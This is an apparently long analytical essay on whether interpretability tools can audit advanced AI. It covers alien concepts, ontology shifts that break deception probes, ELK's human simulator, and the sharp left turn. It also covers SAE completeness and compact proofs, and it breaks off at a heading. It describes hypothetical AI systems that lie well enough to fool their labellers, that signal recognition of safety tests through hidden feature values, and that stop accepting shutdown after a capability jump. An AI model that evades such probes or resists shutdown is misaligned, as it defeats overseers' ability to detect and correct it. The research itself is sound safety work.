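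In the same study, Lomasov and colleagues ran a test more relevant to auditing. They applied their probes to 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. They report a 10 to 20 per cent loss of accuracy, but in their table, probes trained on standard chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points on Chess960, with an average of just under eight across the 18 combinations of concept and method. So the probes for human concepts were less accurate in unfamiliar positions but not useless. However, the network also plays far worse at Chess960, and an auditor would worry more about positions where it plays too well for anyone to follow.

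### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

Alien concepts might be less of a danger if different networks, as they improved, came to represent the world in the same way. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks get larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learned from images and another from text. They supported it with measurements showing that the representations of better models were more alike.

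One way to measure the resemblance is to give both networks the same items, list each item's nearest neighbours in each network, and count the neighbours the two lists share. If robins sit next to sparrows and thrushes in both networks, the lists agree. Global measures instead compare the arrangement of all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can score well on global measures by chance. For unrelated networks, a global score grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in the representation and n is the number of items, so wider networks score higher even when they are no more alike. The neighbour measure has a chance level of k/(n − 1) for lists of k neighbours, whatever the width, which is 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,001 items.

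Depth also inflates the similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks offer 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks offer 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, pairing robins in one network with, say, lorries in the other, and recomputing the best match many times. They counted only similarity above the shuffled level. After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items no longer matched.

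The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that it can remove a global trend because of how it treats the maximum over layers, and conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global results hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may be spurious correlation. Both Gröger and colleagues and their critics accept the agreement about neighbours.

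Convergence probably helps less with alien concepts than it seems to. Two networks can agree about which inputs are neighbours and still group them in a way that no person would. Convergence could even strengthen the first premise. If networks converge because they model the same reality, and that reality is best described in terms humans haven't found, then better networks will move away from human concepts together. The Chicago essay gives this as one of its reasons for expecting alien concepts. Convergence would still have a practical benefit, because a concept that researchers had painstakingly worked out in one network would probably turn up in others. But most of the networks in these comparisons learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, so some agreement with human categories is unsurprising. AlphaZero is better evidence about such agreement because it had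 no such material.

### Signs that a human vocabulary is missing something

Researchers might at least find out that they lack a concept before they know what it is. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls, but after a dive into the ocean, both have fallen. The change in depth broke the expected relation between the two distances, and a traveller without the concept of depth sees only a contradiction.

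A trio is frustrated when the product of the signs of its three pairwise relations is negative. Here, the two polar distances oppose each other and depth opposes both, so all three signs are −1 and their product is −1. Parisini and colleagues looked for such trios by comparing two known concepts with the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned. They had to weight each direction by its effect on the model's task, because ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably reveal the frustration.

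They also calculated what it costs to use human concepts alone. In a simplified mathematical setting, where the variables are Gaussian and their relations linear, the best possible accuracy on a yes-or-no task is

½ + (1/π) · arctan(√(s/u)),

where s is the strength of the signal that the known concepts can supply and u is everything they miss, including noise. If s and u are equal, the best achievable accuracy is 75 per cent. If s is a quarter of u, it is about 65 per cent. In 600 simulated datasets, a hidden concept that contradicted the known ones lowered the accuracy of models confined to human concepts, compared with a hidden concept that reinforced them. It made no significant difference to unrestricted models. An auditor could use the gap between the two kinds of model as a warning that the human vocabulary is incomplete.

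The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues withheld sentiment intensity from a task of detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, and wing pattern from a task of telling gulls from terns in photographs. In both tasks, frustration fell when they restored the concept. The p-value was 0.0488 each time, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it came from ten cross-validation runs that share most of their training data. The withheld concepts were also ones that people already have, and depth was easy to identify for readers who know that the Earth is round. The experiments suggest that researchers may be able to notice a missing concept, but nobody in them had to work out an unknown one.

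### Whether gradual growth gives people time

None of these versions of the objection depends on a capability jump. Yudkowsky's item 33, read literally, is pace-independent because it describes a model that already existed. Olah's version is level-dependent. The objection becomes rate-dependent if it is restricted to concepts that people could learn. Suppose each new model brings 60 alien concepts that auditors need, and experts can master ten a month. If a model arrives every six months, the experts keep up. If one arrives every two months, they fall another 40 concepts behind with each model and are 240 behind after a year.

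Small steps could also help researchers learn a model's concepts, because people learn difficult concepts in order, prerequisites first, and a series of slightly stronger models could introduce them in roughly that order. Some of this benefit might survive even a jump in capability. In the study of how AlphaZero acquired its knowledge, its openings developed rapidly at about the same stage of training at which many human concepts became readable in the network, so concepts can evidently arrive in a burst within one training run. If developers save copies of the network during training, researchers can study the burst in stages, even if the public sees only the finished model.

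A slow takeoff only postpones the difficulty with concepts that people cannot use or cannot state. More years between models would not let anyone hold ten million combinations in memory. Notation, computers and the division of labour among specialists have extended what people can work with, so the limit isn't fixed, but some limit still exists.

Olah and Yudkowsky both expect alien concepts in sufficiently strong models but disagree about where such concepts begin, and on present evidence Olah is closer to the truth. The more important disagreement is over the second premise, that interpretability has to express a model's features in human terms. This premise holds for microscope AI. It also holds for the strong claim that interpretability can show a model to be safe, because the untranslated features could include whatever makes it dangerous. For the weak claim, an audit can leave most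 features untranslated as long as it finds the few needed to answer human questions, such as whether the model treats its own statement as false.

Yudkowsky answers this in item 30 of the MIRI essay, arguing that a really useful plan from a superhuman AI would depend on facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out its consequences even if they read all of it. That is a good argument against letting humans approve such plans by reading them, but a weaker one against a probe for deception, which doesn't require anyone to understand the plan. Researchers would fit the probe to cases simple enough to check and then rely on it in cases nobody can follow, and nobody has yet shown how well that works on a model stronger than its auditors. The probe would also detect only what the model represents as deception, so it would miss a strong model's route to harm if none of the concepts involved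 resembled deception.

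## Ontology shifts between one model and the next

A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it represents. In an ontology shift, the concepts a model uses change, and labels fitted to the earlier concepts no longer apply. For example, researchers fit a deception probe to one particular model. If its successor organises the same subject differently, the probe may respond to something else while its output still looks normal. The objection about alien concepts depends on the limits of what people can learn, but the objection from ontology shifts would hold even if people could learn every concept in the new model, as long as their labels still described the old one.

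### A deception probe after retraining

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The model represents deception along the direction (1, 0) and role-play, in which it speaks as a fictional character, along (0, 1). Researchers train a probe that reads the first number and raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.5. A real lie scores 1 and role-play scores 0.

The developer then retrains the model on a large amount of fiction, and both directions turn by 75 degrees. Deception now points along (0.26, −0.97) and role-play along (0.97, 0.26). The new model separates the two concepts as cleanly as the old one did, but the old probe still measures only the first coordinate. Role-play therefore scores 0.97 and sets off the alarm, while a real lie scores 0.26 and does not.

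Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 1,000 role-plays and five real lies. Reviewers would probably soon notice that the probe was flagging harmless role-plays, but nothing would alert them to the five lies it missed. If they raised the cut-off to 0.98 to stop the false alarms, the probe would detect nothing.

A simple turn like this is easy to repair, because researchers can fit a new probe to the same labelled examples. Repair is harder if a concept splits. The old model might have used one feature for every false statement, while the new one uses separate features for telling a story, telling a white lie and hiding something from its operators. Someone then has to decide which of these the label was meant to cover, and the old examples may not include cases that distinguish them.

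Directions also drift within a single training run, so this kind of shift doesn't require a capability jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that probes and SAEs trained on one checkpoint of a model work less well on another checkpoint from the same run. Features continue to drift after their meanings have settled, although they eventually stabilise.

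### Translating an old ontology into a new one

An agent's own goals can have the same problem, as de Blanc explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, and the goal would then have no clear meaning.

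De Blanc looked for a translation φ that turns each state in the new ontology into a probability distribution over states in the old one. If the old utility function U measures how desirable each old state is, then U(φ(s)) gives a value for a new state s. An auditor could carry labels across the same way, by translating the new model's state into the old concepts and then applying the old label. Both the values and the labels would then depend on φ. De Blanc chose φ, together with a translation in the other direction, so that each ontology could stand in for the other when predicting sensor readings and the effects of actions.

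He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, a simple search found a translation that matched the old right end to the new one, so the goal survived. The new middle place corresponded about equally to the two old places between the ends.

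If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the agent would have counted the new middle place as about half right. The sensors can distinguish the ends of the corridor, but they give the same reading at every place in between. A label for deception is more like a label for one of these middle places, because a good lie can look the same as an honest statement from outside.

De Blanc also required a good method to translate almost exactly between two nearly identical ontologies, since both model the same reality. That would be reassuring about small shifts, but it is a requirement, not a finding about neural networks. His own method, which he described as ad hoc, is too slow for large ontologies. A nearly exact translation at each step also doesn't guarantee a good one after twenty steps.

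### The direct translator and the human simulator

Ten years later, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examined the translation between an AI's concepts and people's. In its main example, an AI controls a vault that holds a diamond. A network called the predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the forecast footage looks fine. To forecast that footage accurately, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internals to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

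They can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer all of those correctly:

- The direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
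- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. If the tampering would fool a person, it reports that the diamond is safe.

ARC calls one part of the problem, matching the model's concepts to human ones, "ontology identification." In its announcement, ARC describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty its report discusses.

Retraining the predictor is much more likely to break the direct translator than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues describe a direct translator that decides whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. Many changes to the predictor would turn this translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator would continue to give plausible answers because it uses only the footage. A developer who always kept whichever reporter still sounded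 sensible after retraining could therefore end up with the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, but a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other.

ARC's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising complex reporters. This might favour the direct translator, which needs to locate only a few concepts, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's concepts diverge from ours, while the simulator stays the same size, so past some point the penalty favours the simulator. ARC's later post *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by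 using that state as a random seed to choose among situations that would look the same to a person.

These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. ARC rejected any method for which it could find a plausible failure, partly because a method that works at human level might break soon afterwards. Christiano and colleagues also thought ontology identification might be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty.

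A deception probe can fail in much the same way as the human simulator. Researchers train the probe on statements they know to be lies, so it may learn to detect only lies that people would recognise. That is enough for a weak model, but if a model lies well enough to fool the people labelling its statements, such a probe would miss its most convincing lies even if the probe's direction had not moved. Refitting the probe wouldn't help much, because the same people would supply the new labels.

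### Many safeguards failing at once

The most abrupt version of the objection comes from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI begins to perform well far outside the situations it was trained on and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but the training that made it behave well does not carry over. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about how to think effectively, while nothing comparable pulls the AI's goals towards the ones people want. He imagines a company that has trained its systems to follow instructions and accept being shut down. After the turn, the systems are capable in new situations but no longer willing to be shut down in them. Soares says the turn does not require recursive self-improvement.

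In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky adds that a fast gain in capability may break many safeguards at once. He illustrates this with human evolution, which selected people for reproduction. Farming came about 40,000 years into what he treats as a 50,000-year takeoff and had not yet turned people away from reproducing, but contraception later did.

It would be much worse for safeguards to fail all at once than occasionally. Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing on the next model. If the failures are independent, all five fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If all five depend on the new model still using the old concepts, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't, the probability is at least 1 in 10. Interpretability is supposed to catch what behavioural tests miss, but it provides little protection if the same change defeats both.

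In *On how various plans miss the hard bits*, Soares applies this to interpretability. Much of the post consists of imaginary conversations with other researchers, and he warns that he may be misrepresenting them. He compares ARC's reporter to a project that scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The researchers decode the visual cortex and keep up as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools for reading vision are little help in understanding how it thinks about topology. He expects the reporter to fail in the same way, just as the AI's abilities begin to generalise. If the reporter did keep up, it would itself be a very capable system, and someone would have to keep it honest too.

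Soares thinks interpretability would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it easy to direct at a chosen concept, and the tools provided enough understanding to direct it. He is sceptical of all three conditions, but he strongly supports more interpretability research because he expects it to make some other plan more effective. He is therefore arguing against relying on interpretability alone, which is compatible with the weak claim that it provides useful evidence.

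Critics of the sharp left turn have mostly attacked the comparison with evolution. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reports Quintin Pope's argument that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they pass on ideas far faster, and that language models won't make a similar leap because they already absorb human ideas quickly. The review answers that progress also requires judging which ideas make sense and building on those, and that an AI able to do all of this could go far beyond human knowledge. That is a good reason to expect large gains eventually, but AI systems could acquire these abilities gradually over many models.

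Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman replied to Soares. Armstrong calls the splitting of a coarse concept into finer ones "model splintering", and wants an AI's goals to update whenever its model of the world changes. His test used pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the word always agreed, so the label could refer to either. The algorithm was meant to notice both possible meanings when it encountered pictures in which they disagreed, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and ask a person which was right. Researchers could apply the same idea to a deception probe by searching for cases that involve lying or role-play but not both, and having people label those first.

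Soares thinks this is worth doing but too shallow to help with a sharp left turn. He prefers John Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which is based on the hypothesis that the world largely determines which concepts are useful. If it does, researchers might be able to identify a concept in a way that is "stable to changes in the AI's ontology". But Soares doubts the hypothesis, and the evidence that networks converge on the same representations is too limited to settle the matter.

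### Sudden changes during training

Soares expects a leap in capability to come with a leap in how the AI thinks. People reassured by continuous takeoff may be assuming that smooth progress in capability means smooth change in how the AI thinks. Neither is guaranteed, and researchers have studied the connection between capability and internal changes most closely during the training of single models.

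*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers throughout their training. An induction head is a part of an attention layer that continues a repeated pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it looks back to what followed the earlier "cat" and makes "sat" a more likely next word. The paper also measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by comparing each model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same short period as most of this ability. The period runs from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to Barez and colleagues, and the overall training error shows only a small bump.

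When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time during training, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In large models, the evidence was only correlational.

A model's overall error and its average score over many benchmarks can both improve smoothly while single skills improve suddenly. A smooth training curve or capability index is therefore weak evidence that the model's internals also changed smoothly.

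The change may have been less sudden than it looked. A developer who saved a copy every 100 million tokens would have about 25 copies from the period in which the heads formed. Barez and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed the pattern gradually and only their combined effect was sharp. More importantly, the heads formed early in training, so two successive finished models would both have them. Olsson and colleagues found that many of the heads' effects varied smoothly from small models to large ones, which suggested to them that the mechanism was the same. This suggests a tool might carry over to a slightly larger model, but doesn't guarantee it, because later work that Barez and colleagues describe found induction heads turning into a different kind of head, which then did much of the learning from examples.

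Grokking shows the reverse pattern, in which behaviour changes suddenly but the internals change gradually. A network quickly learns its training examples, fails on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly gets them right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully reverse-engineered small transformers that had grokked modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The networks had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine plus five is 270 plus 150 degrees. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is two.

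Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built up the rotation algorithm, and finally removed the memorised answers. Most of the algorithm had therefore formed before the improvement appeared in the network's behaviour.

This is hard to use as an early warning because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished algorithm before they knew what to measure. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to large-scale training. They do report the same order of events in other language models. In one study, grammar-tracking attention patterns formed before scores on a grammar test rose. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed during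 a plateau, before factual knowledge improved. Researchers have also fine-tuned small models to forecast whether some abilities would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Such forecasts give useful warning of a new ability, but they don't show which concepts the model will use to perform it.

### Whether many small shifts could do the same damage

The 75-degree turn that ruined the deception probe could just as well have happened in five steps of 15 degrees, one with each new model. If researchers never refitted the probe, its scores would change as follows:

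| Models since researchers fitted the probe | Score for a real lie | Score for role-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

By the third model the probe cannot tell lies from role-play, and by the fifth it is as wrong as it would have been after a single jump. Small shifts can therefore do as much damage as a jump if nobody checks for them. If researchers refit the probe to every model, the score it gives a lie falls by only about 3 per cent between refits, so this version of the objection depends on how quickly models change.

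How researchers refit the tools to each new model also matters. Suppose they carry labels forward by matching each feature in the old model to the most similar one in the new model, and 95 per cent of the matches are correct each time. After ten models, only about 60 per cent of the labels would have come through without an error. To stop errors from accumulating, researchers could test each new model on questions with known answers, for example by instructing it to lie about facts they can check. That would work for lies that people can verify, but the human simulator problem remains for lies that would fool the labellers. This problem is level-dependent because it arises once a model can fool the labellers, even if it acquired that skill gradually over many years.

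Only the collapse of many safeguards at once requires a capability jump, or models that follow each other too quickly for anyone to check them in between. With smaller steps and enough time, some safeguards would probably fail before others, on a model still too weak to do the worst damage, and developers could learn from the failure. Soares doubts that developers will get much more warning than they already have. He says he might change his mind if AI systems passed certain ability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he expects to recognise those thresholds only when he sees them. This makes his prediction hard to test before the turn happens.

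## Incomplete explanations

Even if researchers could refit their tools perfectly to every new model, they would still have to decide when they had seen enough of it to trust it. They can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding one, but to show that it contains none, they have to account for nearly everything it computes, which no existing method comes close to doing.

In his 2025 post *interpretability will not reliably find deceptive ai*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, asks how researchers who find no deception circuits (connected parts of the network that produce deception) could know they hadn't missed them. He asks whether they would have to understand 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99, to rule this out. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks a failure to show this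 is only weak evidence that the model is aligned.

A percentage of this kind doesn't translate directly into safety. Suppose again that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that an audit covering 99 per cent of it finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.1 per cent only if a dangerous mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. If four out of five dangerous mechanisms lie in the unexplained 1 per cent, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleanly structured part of a model rather than its long tail of messy special cases, but he says he can't be sure.

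### How researchers measure completeness

Completeness is the degree to which an explanation accounts for everything a model computes, including computations it rarely performs. There are several ways to measure it, and the same explanation can score very differently on each.

Variance explained compares an SAE's reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x. The unexplained fraction is

mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²,

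where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average leaves everything unexplained, and a perfect one leaves nothing. The measure weights each part of the activation by its size, which may have little to do with its importance. If a direction makes up 0.1 per cent of the variance but determines whether the model lies, an SAE could omit it and still explain 99.9 per cent.

The loss recovered score measures how well the reconstruction works inside the model. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers record the loss of the intact model (L), the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer (R), and the loss when they delete those activations, for example by setting them to zero (D). The score is (D − R)/(D − L).

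Researchers use causal tests to check their explanation of a component, not just whether they can reproduce its output. In causal scrubbing, they replace an activation with one from a different input that their explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if an attention head responds only to whether a word is French, replacing its activation on one French word with its activation on another shouldn't hurt the model's performance. If performance falls, the explanation has left something out.

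Early scores on such tests were low, even for single attention heads. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a published dialogue, estimated that the standard account of induction heads, that they continue repeated patterns, recovers about 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. For a head in GPT-2 Small that suppresses copying, one of the best-understood components at the time, one explanation recovered 77 per cent and a more specific one recovered 30 to 40 per cent. The test itself may cause part of the shortfall, because swapping activations puts the network into states that never occur in normal use.

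Proof is the strictest measure because it guarantees a minimum level of performance over a whole set of inputs, even if everything the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible.

### A tenth of GPT-4's compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from one layer of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network. Setting that layer's activations to zero increases GPT-4's loss, and using the SAE's reconstruction instead avoided 98.2 per cent of that increase. But zeroing the layer does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, so they preferred a comparison based on training compute. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute would.

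An invented scaling law shows how both figures can describe the same result. Let C be a model's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and suppose that its loss is

L(C) = 1 + C^(−0.05).

The 1 stands for unpredictability in the text that no model can remove. GPT-4 then has a loss of 2. Suppose zeroing the layer raises the loss to 8.8.

| Equivalent training compute | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
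| 1% | 2.259 | 96.2% |
| 10% | 2.122 | 98.2% |
| 50% | 2.035 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 2.005 | 99.92% |
| 100% | 2.000 | 100% |

In this example, the last tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by only 0.12, so an SAE that adds 0.12 brings the model back to the loss it would have had with 10 per cent of the compute. To raise that figure to 90 per cent, researchers would have to make the added loss about 23 times smaller, but loss recovered would rise by less than two percentage points.

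One side in the 2023 dialogue used this kind of reasoning to argue that explanations of large models need to cover about 99 per cent of performance. By a rough estimate, an explanation that covered less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's improvement over a simple word-frequency baseline would account for performance no better than GPT-3.5's. An explanation could therefore cover 90 per cent and include only abilities that were never a safety concern. The other side replied that the important differences between the two models may lie in a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. If so, an average over all text is a poor guide to whether an explanation includes those differences, and even a high score is less reassuring.

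The 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of GPT-4 researchers understood. The reconstruction replaced only one layer while the rest of the network ran as usual, and it would have worked just as well if nobody had labelled any features.

Anthropic's methods have since moved beyond reconstructing one layer. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graphs trace computation across layers and succeed on about a quarter of prompts. Because this figure is a share of prompts, it can't be compared directly with the 10 per cent.

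### The error that remains

A larger dictionary reduces an SAE's error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their results much better than one approaching zero. They suggested that activations might contain another kind of structure, or unstructured noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in SAEs for three small open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using a linear map, they could predict about half of the error from the original activation, though this ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across SAEs. This suggests that SAEs are mostly failing to learn certain large groups of directions, which better training or larger dictionaries might recover.

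The part of the SAE error that a linear map could not predict is more worrying for ambitious interpretability. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew by several orders of magnitude, provided the average number of active features stayed the same. Suppose an SAE leaves 20 per cent of the variance unexplained, with half of that in this part. If the pattern held, enlarging the dictionary would never bring the unexplained share below 10 per cent.

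Leaving out the unpredictable part of the SAE error raised the models' loss in proportion to that part's size, so it isn't harmless noise. But it may contain few ordinary features. New SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on it reconstructed their input less accurately and produced less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part.

This limit may not be permanent. Engels and colleagues extrapolated from SAEs of existing sizes on small models, and they reduced the persistent error somewhat by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers. They also found that the size of the total error on each token is easy to predict, and that large SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones. Auditors could therefore tell where their explanation is weakest and concentrate other tests there.

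### Why there may be no complete list of features

An auditor who hopes to check every feature in a model needs a definite list of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs supply one. The paper calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into simpler ones).

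"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding features from a larger SAE, one at a time, to a smaller SAE trained on the same model. If a feature duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, the reconstruction got worse. If it supplied information the smaller SAE had missed, the reconstruction improved. The larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B had many features of both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

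Larger dictionaries have a different problem. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". This reduces the sparsity penalty because each picture needs only one active feature instead of two, but the list of features no longer shows that blue squares and blue circles have a colour in common. Leask and colleagues found real cases by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

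"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" leaves open whether a canonical set of units exists, and recommends choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. That is sensible advice for someone looking for a particular flaw. But an auditor who has checked every entry in one dictionary can't conclude that a different dictionary would reveal nothing new.

Even a perfect reconstruction might not explain how a network works. In a comment on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Lucius Bushnaq imagines a network that draws animals using fifty variables, such as furriness and tail length. An SAE trained on its activations might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant" because those combinations are common in the data. But the half of the network that does the drawing never uses the concept of a giraffe, and it would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty variables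 correctly. The SAE's features would reflect a pattern in the data and reveal little about how the network draws.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thinks this is less of a problem for language models. These models perform a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time, so seldom-active features suit them better than they would suit a network that only draws animals. A third, Sam Marks, says he and his collaborators trained SAEs on a small language model, Pythia-70m, after randomising its weights. Most of the features had no clear pattern, and the most interesting ones responded only to particular tokens. SAE features in trained models therefore probably reflect something the model has learned, although this doesn't prove that the model computes with them.

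Two papers support some of these worries. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs and probes on known concepts, including sentiment, grammatical voice and tense. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread across many features. An auditor who found a feature for deception could therefore have found only part of how the model represents it. Steering one feature also often changed several concepts, even in idealised settings, so a feature that responds to only one concept may still affect others when steered. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) similarly reports redundant features and features with hidden multiple meanings.

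### Compact proofs

Researchers can prove that a very small network works. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer networks, each with a single attention head, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The head gave about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

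The researchers wrote programs that compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. A program can simply try all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no understanding of the network. Programs that use more of the explanation need less computation, but they guarantee less:

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
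| Treat the parts of the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

A language model makes the first method impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10²⁰ possible inputs of only four tokens.

The guarantees weaken because a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of 0.01, up or down. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Without information about how the errors combine, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this compounding of errors without apparent structure as a key challenge. They found it in a one-layer network, and it would probably be much worse in a model with dozens of layers.

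An explanation can be good even if the guarantee derived from it is weak. Leaving out one mathematical refinement reduced the 70 per cent guarantee to 35 per cent, although the researchers understood the network equally well. Even so, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to test mechanistic explanations produced by other methods, because such proofs reward accuracy and simplicity.

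Applying them to deception would also require a formal definition of deception, and "never misleads its operators" is harder to define exactly than "picks the largest number."

### Running only the part that people understand

A commenter under Nanda's post proposes a way to avoid proving a negative. If researchers understand 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1 per cent would then never run. The reduced model might still be good enough to automate research, or to supervise other models while researchers try to explain the rest.

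This proposal is clever because researchers would no longer need to know what the unexplained part contains, only whether the model is still useful without it, which is much easier to test. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted performed like a weaker but still capable model, so losing some performance might be acceptable.

One respondent accepts the idea in principle but argues that explanations cover far less than the proposal needs. As far as the respondent knows, no explanation has covered more than about 20 to 50 per cent of its target, and those targets were tiny parts of models. A model reduced to its explained parts would then be nowhere near able to do research.

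Another reply is that an SAE's reconstruction may not be fully explained, because it can carry information that its labels don't mention. Suppose a feature labelled "Texas" has a strength of 0.80 in ordinary conversations about Texas and 0.81 when the model has recognised a safety test. The label is right both times, but the later layers receive the exact number and could respond to the difference. Running the model on the reconstruction would preserve this hidden signal.

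The same reply grants that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this problem. But it raises the concern that 99.9 per cent of a model would include a very long list of rules of thumb, each reasonable alone, whose combined effect nobody could predict. A superintelligence might also deliberately hide something in a system that people thought they understood. The writer mainly doubts whether anyone can reach such a level of understanding, and on present evidence that is the more serious difficulty.

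### The case for continuing

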